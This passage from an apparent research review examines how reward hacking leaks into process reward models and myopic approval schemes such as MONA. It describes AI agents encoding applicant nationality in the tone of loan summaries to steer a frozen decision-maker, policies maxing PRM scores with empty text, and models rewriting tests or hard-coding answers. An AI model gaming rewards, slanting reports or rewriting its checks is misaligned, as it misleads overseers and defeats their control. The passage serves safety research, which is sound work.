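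Xie and colleagues got much lower figures on a subset of PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled the steps of solutions to harder problems. Hard labels from seven continuation policies agreed with the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time. The largest policy, with 32 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter policies that specialized in maths. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such labels can be wrong. The sixth step of a solution contains an obvious error, but the continuation policy corrects it and reaches the right answer, so the step gets a positive label.

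Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tested how such labels affect a PRM. They trained PRMs on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels, on the same samples with labels from a large language model judge, and on 264,000 samples with human labels. They evaluated the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on solutions with an error and solutions without one.

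| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when choosing the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The Monte Carlo PRM was the worst at finding errors, despite being trained on over three times as much data as the human-labelled one. Some of this gap is expected because ProcessBench tests correctness, while the Monte Carlo labels measure value. Zhang and colleagues made a more telling comparison using only the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. They tested two PRMs that they had built from the same base model. Averaged over four problem sets, the PRM trained on the published Math-Shepherd labels located the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.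 On the hardest set, which had 259 such solutions, the figures were 1.2% and 28.2%.

The last column of the table shows the opposite ranking. In this test, each PRM chose one of eight candidate solutions, and only the final answer counted. The differences are small, and a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. Still, the reversal makes sense if some right answers come from flawed solutions, because a PRM that penalizes flaws will sometimes reject a right answer. A developer who compared these models only by outcomes would choose the one worst at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues also had people check solutions with right answers and found that hidden errors became more common as problems got harder.

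These flawed steps, though, were mistakes that a later step happened to repair or cancel out, not setup actions, and a policy gains nothing by making them on purpose. The experiments show that outcome labels credit steps the designers would reject and that a PRM trained on those labels mostly fails to identify such steps, but they don't show an agent learning to prepare an exploit.

### Inherited exploits and flaws of the PRM

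A policy trained against a PRM can also raise its PRM scores without solving more problems. The usual cause is error in the PRM, which gives high scores to steps that earn no reward in the end. The scores then rise while the observed reward stays flat or falls, so the ordinary answer check is enough to expose the problem. Leakage looks similar, but the PRM has correctly learned that a step using an inherited exploit leads to observed reward. Its scores and the observed reward therefore rise together, and only an audited outcome reveals the problem.

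Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. With a PRM from the Skywork series, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of right answers never exceeded 3–4%. A model this small can't solve many AIME problems under any reward, so the low accuracy alone is weak evidence that the PRM is flawed. The stronger evidence is that the score rose as if the model were solving many of the problems.

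Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what had raised the score. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training came from wording. They also searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that would raise the same PRM's score for wrong solutions. The best string raised it from 0.24 to 0.95, and worked almost as well on problems from the following year. A larger Skywork PRM mostly resisted this attack.

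The other PRM in the training experiment failed faster. It was the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had released after cleaning up its labels, and it beat every other PRM of similar size in their comparison on ProcessBench. Within 100 training steps, its score reached 1.0 and the share of right answers dropped to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The PRM checks for wrong steps, and that sentence contains no error. In another test, deleting the question lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average, so they seem to depend little on whether a solution makes progress.

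The result complicates the advice to train on correctness instead of value. A good estimate of value would give that sentence a low score, since announcing a solution doesn't make success more likely. But the Skywork PRM does estimate the chance of success, and the policy still exploited it.

Choudhury found a milder version of the same problem in agents playing ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Over three rounds of collecting episodes, refitting the PRM and training the policy, the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. But when Choudhury kept training against a PRM fitted to 10,000 episodes, the success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's scores kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once something went wrong,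 but their scores all rose together.

In both studies the observed outcome stalled or got worse, so the policies were exploiting flaws in the PRMs. Neither study could easily have found an inherited exploit, because an agent can do little to cheat a comparison with a known answer or a check that the mug is in the cabinet. Refitting a flawed PRM on new episodes tends to correct it, because they contain the failures it missed, and Choudhury reports that refitting helped. If the policy had been using a real exploit, the new episodes would have contained more successes, and refitting would have raised the setup's score.

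### Cleaning the labels

Several groups have tried to remove noise from Monte Carlo labels, with a lot of success on ProcessBench. They define noise as any difference between a step's label and its correctness, whether caused by too few samples or by a continuation policy that is too weak or too good at repairing mistakes. An exploit that reliably earns reward is a different problem, because the success rate after its setup really is high.

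Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, correct for the strength of the continuation policy. They divide a step's success rate $c$ by the policy's success rate from the bare question, which they call its self-confidence $SC$, and cap the result at 1:

$$\hat{c} = \min\!\left(\frac{c}{SC},\ 1\right)$$

They use this soft label for steps near the first apparent error and hard labels elsewhere. Combined with a data selection rule, this raised the F1 score from 19.9 to 59.1. In the running example at $h = 0.6$, with setups in a tenth of the episodes, the policy passes the tests in 71% of all episodes. The setup's label would be 0.80 / 0.71, capped at 1, and the label for reading the code would be 0.70 / 0.71, or about 0.99. On the harder task from the previous section, where honest work succeeds 10% of the time without the setup and 5% with it, the labels at the same $h$ would be 1 and 0.66.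 The correction narrows the gap in both cases, but the setup still gets the highest possible label.

The rule for selecting data could do more harm. When the policy usually succeeds on a question, Ding and colleagues accept its solutions with right answers as fully correct, without checking the steps. This is sensible for maths, where they had found that such solutions contain few hidden errors. In a coding environment, however, a reliable exploit would make the policy succeed most of the time. Episodes that used the exploit would then enter the training data with every step marked correct, including the steps that set it up.

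Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio and mark a step as correct when the ratio exceeds 0.5. The setup's ratio in the running example is about 1.1.

In the first stage of Xie and colleagues' two-stage method, a language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step revised the step being evaluated. If so, the success no longer counts in that step's favour. This is a good test for repaired mistakes, and it raised the F1 score from 30.4 to 44.3. But an exploit uses its setup without revising it, so the exploited continuation still counts as a success.

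In the second stage, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels, replace any label that differs too much from its prediction with the prediction itself, and train again. This brought the F1 score to 57.4. If the data contain an exploit, however, replacing labels this way could widen the gap between the step that sets up the exploit and an honest step. In the hard-label calculation, the setup gets positive labels 57% of the time and the honest step 34%. Suppose the PRM predicts exactly these averages and the developers replace labels that are off by more than 0.5. After the setup, a label of 0 is 0.57 away from the prediction and rises to 0.57, while a label of 1 stays. After the honest step, a label of 1 is 0.66 away and drops to 0.34, while a label of 0 stays. The new averages are about 0.81 and 0.11, so one round widens the gap from 0.23 to 0.70. A real PRM wouldn't predict exactly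 these averages, and the cut-off of 0.5 is only an illustration. But the rule moves unusual labels towards the usual result, which is success after a setup once the exploit works often enough.

Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language model judge agree on where the first error is, or that there is none. About 40% of their data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Whether the filter stops a leak depends on the judge. Programmers routinely make files writable, and if the judge finds no error in that step, it will agree with the Monte Carlo labels and the exploited episode will stay in the data. If the judge marks the step as an error, the filter discards the episode instead of giving the setup a low label. The PRM is then trained on fewer setups, but it gets no example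 that teaches it to score them low.

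## Experiments in which approval depended on outcomes

None of the PRM studies gave the policy much chance to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues gave their agent that chance in a variant of the loan task that based approval for a summary on the decision that followed it. They list six ways of constructing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, and this variant tests one of them.

| Where the approval comes from | Which exploits can earn approval |
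|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Only those that fit the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Those whose setup looks useful to the overseer |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team, makes the forecast | Those that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't recognize |
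| The overseer finishes the episode in a realistic simulator or the real environment, and the score counts | Those that the overseer completes, knowingly or not |
| The agent finishes the episode in a realistic simulator, and the consequences count | Any that work in the simulator |
| The real episode runs to its end, and its reward counts as in ordinary RL | Any that ordinary RL can learn |

An overseer who asks only whether an action would help them finish the job themselves can't approve a step towards a plan that is beyond their own abilities. This is very safe, but it wastes much of what a more capable agent could offer. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be right to predict instead how useful the action will be if the agent carries on with the job, because people judge plans more easily than they produce them. They class the approval in their main experiments as this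 kind. Lindner, for example, told Filan that he quite often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself.

A stronger predictor lets the overseer approve a wider range of plans, but the overseer then has to worry about why it predicts success. Filan described how this can fail even when the overseer makes the prediction. Suppose an agent sets up another optimizer, perhaps a computer program or a company, and the overseer checks that it has the right target. The overseer can correctly predict that the optimizer will hit the target without knowing how, and so approve it even though it will use bad means. Lindner agreed that this moves the outcome reward forward into the approval.

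In the lower half of the table, scores replace forecasts. If the agent finishes the episode in a simulator, this eliminates only the exploits that need a real-world feature the simulator lacks. Farquhar and colleagues remark that a developer could just as well run ordinary RL in the simulator. Filan made a similar point about the *Q-function*, which gives the expected return from taking an action and then following a given policy. He said that if the approval is the Q-function of the actual reward, training does the same thing as normal RL.

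The table doesn't include a foresight model fitted to realized outcomes. Such a model estimates a Q-function for whatever policy produced its data. Like the overseers in the upper half of the table, it makes a forecast, but it forecasts the score from the lower half.

Heath reads the list as a conjecture that safety falls steadily as approval depends more on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues call the order rough, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, a loan officer who ignored tone could run every episode to its end in a simulator and never reward a slanted summary. A prediction market might reward one, even though it ranks as safer.

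It also matters whether anyone looks at the simulated outcome or only at its score. Filan imagined an agent that happens to find a mildly neurotoxic chemical that makes its overseer feel good. An overseer who foresees that they will approve later might take that as a sign of success and approve now. Lindner replied that a simulation could help, because someone who watched themselves take the chemical and then approve would be more sceptical than someone who gave a rating after taking it. In the loan experiment, nobody looked at the simulated outcome, and the approval was its score.

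### The frozen decision-maker

For each application, Farquhar and colleagues drew an income between $10,000 and $100,000 and added random noise to get the applicant's expenses. They labelled the application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. After the flips, they assigned Welsh nationality to every "accept" and English to every "reject". Since the flips were random, the applicant's age, gender, education and occupation don't help predict them. An agent that can't use nationality therefore does best by deciding on whether income exceeds expenses, which earns the average of 0.4 from the first section.

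The variant kept the myopic optimization. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model, whose weights stayed fixed throughout training, read the summary and made the loan decision. The return from that decision became the approval for the summary. This approval is a Monte Carlo step label from a single continuation, as described in the previous section, except that the agent receives it directly as reward and no PRM is trained on it. Farquhar and colleagues relate the design to decoupled approval, a 2020 proposal by Uesato and colleagues for removing an agent's incentive to tamper with its feedback. The design is meant to remove the agent's reason to coordinate with its future self, since its summary gets no reward from its own later decision.

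Let $P$ be the probability that the frozen model accepts the application after reading the summary. The expected approval is then

$$r^A = \begin{cases} 2P - 1 & \text{if the applicant is Welsh} \\ 1 - 2P & \text{if the applicant is English} \end{cases}$$

So the agent gets the most reward by making acceptance as likely as possible for Welsh applicants and as unlikely as possible for English ones. Suppose an English applicant has healthy finances, and the frozen model would accept them 80% of the time after a neutral summary. The agent's average reward for that summary is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. If a more doubtful summary of the same facts lowers acceptance to 40%, the average reward rises to 0.2. This increase of 0.8 is immediate reward for the summary, so myopic optimization reinforces the doubtful tone.

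The agent quickly learned to encode nationality in the sentiment of the summary, and the frozen model then used nationality without seeing it. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the nationality swap from their main experiments, which keeps the original correct answers, the agent's loan decisions changed. MONA with a language model as rater had passed this test.

The swap is a better test than the score. As a simple model, suppose that a share $t$ of decisions follow nationality through the tone, and that the rest rely on honest judgment with an average reward of $b$. The average rewards before and after the swap are

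$$\text{original} = t + (1-t)\,b \qquad\qquad \text{swapped} = -t + (1-t)\,b$$

The gap between the original and swapped scores is $2t$, regardless of how good the honest judgment is. With $b = 0.4$ and $t = 0.1$, the original score is 0.46, only 0.06 above the honest ceiling, and variation between training runs might hide that difference. The swapped score is 0.26, so the gap is 0.20. A decision-maker with poor honest judgment could stay below the ceiling while relying heavily on nationality. With $b = 0.1$ and $t = 0.3$, it would average 0.37 on the original applications and −0.23 on the swapped ones.

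In one transcript from ordinary RL, the agent wrote a slanted summary of an applicant who earned $52,310 a year and spent $47,721, leaving over $4,500. It called the expenses "substantial" and pointed out that it didn't know the applicant's credit history, how long they had held their job, or what the loan was for. All of this was true, but no application in the dataset contained this information. The agent could raise the same doubts about every applicant, so it could signal a rejection by choosing when to raise them. Someone who read only this summary would probably find it careful. The MONA agent's summaries were more neutral and kept to what the application contained.

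### Why freezing the decision-maker did not help

Freezing the decision-maker prevents it and the agent from developing a private code together, but the agent can still learn how the decision-maker already responds to text. A language model needs no special training to treat doubts about an applicant as a reason to reject. Each training episode gives the agent a little more information about which phrases influence the decision-maker, and these are easier to learn because the decision-maker doesn't change.

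Ordinary RL on the same task also first produced slanted summaries that worked on an untrained copy of the model, and a shared code developed later. Freezing the decision-maker probably prevents the code, but the agent can do a lot of harm without it.

In the running example, $h$, the chance that the continuation policy exploits after the setup, was a fixed number. In the loan task, $h$ depends on which summary the agent writes, and training favours the summaries with the highest $h$. A designer who measured how often the frozen model followed nationality at the start of training might find a rate close to zero, because the agent hadn't yet learned to slant its summaries. By the end of training, $h$ would be much higher, even though the frozen model hadn't changed.

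MONA's incentive theorem doesn't apply here, because the approval depends on something that happens after the action. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the summary to the frozen model's decision, then to that decision's return, and then to the approval. The frozen model decides on a side branch of the episode and the agent decides on the main branch, but both start from the same summary. In its second step, the agent earns an immediate reward for matching the label, and a tone that reveals nationality predicts the label better than cash flow does. The agent can therefore learn to follow the tone in that step through myopic optimization alone, which would explain why the swap affected its own decisions.

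It is debatable whether this is still a multi-step reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues say it is, but in the same part of their paper they call the early strategy in ordinary RL "single-step", and that strategy also worked on a frozen model. Once the reader is fixed, the agent only has to write the right summary. The classification matters because their case for MONA relies on single-step hacks being easier to detect. A slanted summary is a single action but is hard to detect, since every sentence in it can be true and the slant only shows up across many applicants. If it counts as a single-step hack, it is a counterexample to the pragmatic argument for preferring single-step hacks.

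### What the loan experiment leaves open

The experiment computed approval by running the frozen model on each new summary, whereas a foresight model would have to predict the result from past data. Running the model gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the observed return, even for a new kind of summary. A foresight model can do that only if its training data contained slanted summaries or it generalizes well from other text, so it might be slower to reward a new slant. It would also make errors that the agent could exploit without influencing any decision. The experiment shows that an accurate signal of hackable returns is enough to bring the hack back under myopic optimization, but not how close a foresight model comes to that signal.

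The task was also unusually favourable to the hack. It had only two steps, so the decision-maker read the agent's text with no other work in between to weaken its effect. Nationality predicted the label perfectly, so a full slant earned 1.0, compared with 0.4 for honest work. If nationality had matched the label only 80% of the time, the best slant would have averaged 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its advantage would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues used only Gemini 1.5 Flash for their language-model agents. A decision-maker from another model family might respond to different cues, though most language models presumably treat openly expressed doubt as a bad sign.

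Another weakness of the comparison is that, in the main loan experiments, the rater checked only whether the summary revealed nationality, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as one very narrow criterion. The rater gave the agent no reward for writing a useful summary, whereas the frozen model's decisions rewarded both usefulness and slant. An overseer who predicted how much each summary would help an honest decision-maker would have been an intermediate case, and a fairer comparison for anyone choosing between human forecasts and outcomes.

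Developers outside safety research use similar rewards. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) describes an encoder that summarizes a person's past answers in ordinary text and a decoder that uses the summary to predict the person's other answers. The encoder writes several summaries of each history, and each earns a reward based on the decoder's accuracy, with a penalty for length and optional rules about structure. The accuracy reward makes sense when the goal is a predictive summary, but it would also reinforce any phrase that happened to improve the decoder's predictions, whether or not the phrase told a human reader anything about the person.

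### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have fitted a value model to hackable returns and then trained a short-horizon agent on the model's scores. The loan experiment had hackable returns but did not fit a model to them. Choudhury's AgentPRM did fit a model and trained the agent one turn at a time, but its household tasks left little room for cheating.

Heath's pilot with learned approval doesn't fill the gap either, because its training labels already identified which outcomes were hacks. He leaves to future work approval based on simulated episodes, finished by either the overseer or the agent. He proposes it as a test of whether safety declines steadily along the list.

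*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, also used loan decisions. It trained language models by RL to base their decisions on simple criteria such as nationality or age, then checked whether their written reasoning mentioned those criteria. When the experimenters flipped the nationality in the prompt but kept the reasoning unchanged, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so most of nationality's influence seems to have passed through the text. Some of the reasoning ended with something close to a verdict, such as a statement that the applicant was likely to repay on time, which makes this result less surprising. The study supports the idea that a criterion can influence a decision through written reasoning, but it doesn't test how approval should be constructed.

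Filan proposed a Go experiment in which a myopic agent's approval would come from a fitted value model, the value function of a program about as strong as a good amateur (5-dan). The experiment would measure how far the agent could surpass that level. Lindner liked the idea. The experiment would show how much capability an agent loses under MONA, but winning at Go is exactly what the designers want, so the returns would contain no exploit that could leak.

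Camera Dropbox would be a better place to look for leakage, because its observed reward does contain an exploit and the environment is small enough to calculate what should happen. Suppose the honest route takes 10 moves, for an observed return of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 20 moves, for a return of 1.80. If the policy blocks the camera but gets only one box in, the camera never sees it and the episode runs to its limit of 50 moves, for a return of 0.50. With $h$ as the chance of getting both boxes in after blocking, the exploit's average exceeds the honest return when

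$$1.8\,h + 0.5\,(1-h) > 0.9, \quad\text{or}\quad h > \frac{0.4}{1.3} \approx 0.31$$

A researcher could fit one value model to episodes from a policy with $h = 0.2$ and another to episodes with $h = 0.5$, then freeze both and train a myopic agent with each. With these invented move counts, the first model should score blocking the camera at 0.76 and the second at 1.15, compared with 0.90 for the honest route. If the calculation is right, only the second agent should learn to block the camera.

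## Exploits the value predictor never saw in training

The experiment proposed for Camera Dropbox needs training episodes in which the policy already uses the exploit. A developer who knew about an exploit could delete every episode that used it and fit the foresight model to the rest. In the running example, the only remaining episodes that made the test file writable would be ones that went on to an honest attempt, so the score for making the file writable would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, below the 0.70 for reading the code.

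But developers rarely know every exploit, and a foresight model also scores actions unlike any in its training data. It can overvalue the setup for an unfamiliar exploit in two ways. It may have learned to associate success with a surface feature, such as short tests, a confident summary or a log with few errors, and the new setup may share that feature. Or it may have learned how the scoring works and infer that the exploit would score well.

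### A surface feature that goes with success

Suppose a developer deletes every episode with a known exploit from a coding dataset. In the remaining episodes, agents whose logs show no errors at the halfway point succeed 80% of the time, compared with 40% for agents whose logs show errors. A foresight model fitted to these episodes learns to give an empty log a high score. Then an agent redirects its error messages away from the log, which no agent did in the training episodes. The log is now empty, so the model gives a score of 0.80, though the program is as broken as before. If the agent had instead fixed one of three errors, the log would still show errors and the score would be close to 0.40. Because hiding the errors scores higher than fixing one, myopic training on these scores teaches the agent to hide them.

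Whether this sets up an exploit depends on the final check. If the check runs a sound test suite, the agent gains nothing by hiding errors. The model predicts that 80% of these episodes will succeed, but only 40% do, so a developer can spot the overestimate and refit the model. If the check counts any run without logged errors as a success, the agent gets full reward for a broken program. The model's prediction then looks slightly too low, and refitting raises it.

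There is decent evidence that PRMs respond to surface features. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps of mathematical solutions by repeating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily. The longer versions got higher scores, even though their meaning and correctness stayed the same. They then estimated the effect of length and subtracted it from the scores of several PRMs. One of these used the Math-Shepherd labels, which makes it a value predictor for mathematics. When it chose the best of 16 solutions to MATH500 problems, the correction made its choices 28% shorter on average, while accuracy went from 46.4% to 47.2%. The correction includes a penalty for length, so shorter choices were expected. But because accuracy didn't fall, the extra length had not been a sign of better solutions.

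Tiwari and colleagues found almost no such bias. When they made solutions wordier, the average score fell by 0.01 with a Qwen PRM and by 0.03 with a Skywork PRM. Some of the disagreement may come from their scoring method. They scored a whole solution by its lowest step for Qwen and its last step for Skywork, so a higher score on any other step wouldn't show up. Such edits can also miss a lot of bias, since wording accounted for nearly half of the score gained in their own training experiment. Researchers can only edit the features they suspect, whereas RL pushes the policy towards any wording that earns a higher score.

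Reward models that score finished answers have similar weaknesses. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which studies how training on human preferences can amplify biases, tested a reward model on pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the term "AI". The model gave the answer with the term a higher score in 76.9% of pairs. Four reward models from other developers more often gave the higher score to the answer without it, so the bias probably came from the first model's training data. Three methods designed to make reward models more robust didn't remove the bias, and with one of them the rate rose to 96.8%. *SteerRM* (2026), a paper on removing such biases, cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than chance when style doesn't indicate which answer is better.

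These models apply their preference for a surface feature to new text, which is all the logging example requires. The tests don't show whether a reward model that has learned one bias extends it to a different kind of exploit.

### Working out what the scoring rewards

Traders in a prediction market are the clearest example of forecasters who understand the scoring. Suppose the overseer in the loan task opens a market on each summary, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay whatever reward the eventual decision earns. The price is then the traders' forecast of the reward, and the overseer uses it as approval.

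Honest decisions in this task earn 0.4 on average. Suppose that after a slanted summary, half the decisions follow nationality, which always gives the rewarded answer, and the other half are honest. The average reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If no trader notices the slant, the contract trades at 0.40. A trader who does notice will buy until the price reaches 0.70, which raises approval for slanted summaries by 0.30.

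Even if the trader has never seen a slanted summary, it only needs to understand that nationality predicts the reward and that the decision-maker responds to tone. The market pays for accuracy, so the trader has no reason to mention that the designers would object. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer rewards the hack without realizing it.

The trader's forecast depends on whether the exploit works, unlike the foresight model's score in the logging example. If the decision-maker ignored tone, the slant would have no effect and the price would stay at 0.40. The foresight model would give an empty log the same high score even if the final check never read the log.

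A foresight model built on a large language model might reason like the trader, since its training data probably included a lot of text about test suites, file permissions and ways to cheat them. Deleting known exploits from its later training data doesn't remove that knowledge, and training it on honest episodes may even add to what it knows. For example, if a test suite never uses large inputs, programs too slow for large inputs still pass, and the model has to learn this to predict outcomes well. It therefore learns what the tests don't check, which an agent also needs to know to exploit them.

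The same leak threshold applies here, but it uses the exploit rate the model expects instead of one measured in its training data. In the running example, the model would have to expect the continuation policy to use the new exploit more than 40% of the time. On a hard task, where honest work rarely succeeds, about 5% can be enough, so a model that assigned an exploit only a small probability could still prefer the setup.

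### Conflicting advice on prediction markets

In Section 3.3 of the MONA paper, on how to implement approval, Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as legitimate but expensive sources of foresight. Their warning about traders in the loan task comes in Section 6.3, on choosing between sources. The team's January 2025 blog post also names a prediction market as a possible basis for approval, but an update about three months later rules out letting the overseer forecast the outcome with a very accurate tool, such as a prediction market, and then rate that outcome, warning that this would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

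Sections 3.3 and 6.3 of the paper are compatible because Section 3.3 applies only the rule against observing consequences, which a market passes, while Section 6.3 compares sources by how safe they are. Section 6.3 doesn't forbid the market, but it gives the overseer reason to worry about whether the traders share the overseer's goals.

The blog posts are compatible if the overseer uses the market only as advice. A forecast might point the overseer to a good plan, which they approve only once they understand why it would work. The update describes the point of MONA as restricting feedback from the future to paths that a trusted human can imagine and approve of. On this reading, the overseer can use a price to help understand an action, but not as a substitute for understanding it. The January post lists the market without making this distinction, so a developer who read only that post could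 reasonably feed the price directly into training.

Even on this reading, a market can follow the rule against observing consequences and still be dangerous. An accurate price equals the average return that an overseer would get by running the episode, so it can reward the same hacks. The update objects to "highly accurate" prediction but sets no limit on accuracy. A limit would be hard to set because a market that foresees honest success better will often foresee exploits better too.

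The market also has to pay its traders eventually, based on realized outcomes. Traders who forecast badly lose money and influence, while those who spot profitable slants gain both. Over many episodes, prices therefore come to reflect past outcomes, much as a foresight model's weights do, even though the outcome of the current action plays no part in its approval.

### Policies that carry hacks to new tasks

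Most experiments on whether reward hacking spreads to new exploits study policies, which choose actions, rather than models that score them. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and the test is in another, but it can edit both. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that had cheated. They then trained the models with RL, rewarding them for passing the test. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test so that any answer would pass.

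To test whether the cheating spread to other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three visible tests per problem. A solution counted as cheating if it copied the expected answers into the program or returned a fixed value that happened to pass. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The third model, Qwen3-8B, reached 17%. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward, since the technique on HumanEval differed from the one they had used in training.

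The percentages leave out solutions that failed the visible tests, so they could also rise if the models got worse at honest programming. That can't easily explain the whole increase, because if the number of cheating solutions stayed at 4, honest passes would have to fall from 96 to about 6 for the share to reach 41%. The percentages also depend on a language model to identify cheating, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

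The same study has the most encouraging result for deleting known exploits. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated throughout RL, even though it could still edit the test. It also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than in any other condition they tried. But two of the eight models they tested learned to cheat during RL without any fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions. Deleting examples was enough for a model that wouldn't have found the exploit by itself, and the deletion required an exact check of which solutions had cheated.

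In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) more directly examine whether a model learns how the scoring works. They trained language models on programming problems whose incomplete test suite had three loopholes. One let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to anything. At intervals during training, they showed each model the same set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass them. Two other language models graded the answers.

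In the main experiment, before cheating became frequent, the model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at explaining exploits. By the end, its programs passed 86% of the incomplete tests on average, while its score on the full tests had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some loopholes, models switched to the ones that still earned reward.

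A foresight model fitted to observed reward has to predict what a flawed check will accept. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to do this separately from judging correctness. But this training rewarded the exploits, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn it from honest episodes. The model may also have already come across the other loopholes earlier in training, which weakens the evidence from its switch to them.

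More distant forms of transfer seem rarer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward functions less than 1% of the time, without having been trained to, but neither retraining them not to game the earlier tasks nor harmlessness training eliminated this behaviour. According to the review, such a series of tasks is unlikely to arise naturally. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking in code scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment, though the paper reports some other misaligned behaviour.

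These rates are hard to apply to a foresight model. A foresight model only has to recognize an exploit that the agent has already tried, which is probably easier than coming up with a new one, as a policy must. But most of these policies had seen or earned reward for cheating, and a foresight model fitted after a thorough deletion would have no such history.

### A value estimator trained without exploits

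One experiment does involve a value predictor that started without exploits in its data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used such a predictor to decide which experiences an agent should learn from. Their method, MCVL, estimates the return of an episode from two learned parts:

$$\hat G = \hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat V_n$$

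MCVL scores policies with an estimator that has two parts. One predicts the reward $\hat r_t$ at each of the first $n$ steps, and the other predicts $\hat V_n$, the return after those steps. When a new experience arrives, MCVL trains one copy of the agent with it and another without it. It scores both resulting policies with the current estimator and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

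In one of their gridworlds, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns 1 per step for each diamond it delivers and loses 1 for each rock. Flipping a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to 10, although the designers still want diamonds. Flipping the switch is the setup action, and delivering rocks afterwards is the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues first trained the estimator in a version without the switch, where it learned to score rocks negatively. When the agent later received 10 for a rock, the copy trained on that experience delivered more rocks, so the estimator gave it a lower score and MCVL discarded the experience.

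In all four gridworlds and all three simulated robot tasks, ordinary RL learned the exploit, while MCVL did about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward. The robot tasks had added exploits, such as a hidden button that gave a reward of 50. The initial data for these tasks came from random movement in the full environment, which was unlikely to trigger the exploits. The estimator kept learning from accepted experiences, so the filter had to keep working after the initial training.

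This is good evidence that a value predictor doesn't automatically give a high score to an exploit it has never seen. But the experiment compared whole policies and didn't measure the score of a setup action such as flipping the switch. To save computation, MCVL also accepts an experience without a check if its reward is close to what the estimator predicted. A setup action that earns no reward, as predicted, would therefore pass unchecked, and MCVL would have to catch the exploit later, when it produces reward. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimator is within $\epsilon$ of the intended return for both copies, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than $2\epsilon$. However, this assumes that the estimator is still accurate for a policy that has started to hack, which is doubtful when the exploit is unfamiliar.

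Another gridworld, Tomato Watering, shows how a surface feature could mislead such an estimator. The agent waters tomatoes that dry out, but it can also step onto a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. For this task, Opryshko and colleagues scored the policies with an environment model whose output the bucket couldn't distort. Without that model, an estimator that had learned to assign high value to watered tomatoes would presumably have assigned even higher value to what the agent sees from the bucket.

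The estimators in these experiments also had no information from outside their own small environments. Nothing in their initial data suggested that scoring could change, so they could hardly have predicted that a switch would change it. A foresight model built on a language model would start with information that scoring can change, so the success of MCVL is little evidence about whether deleting known exploits would be enough for such a model.

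## Labelling the training data with audited outcomes

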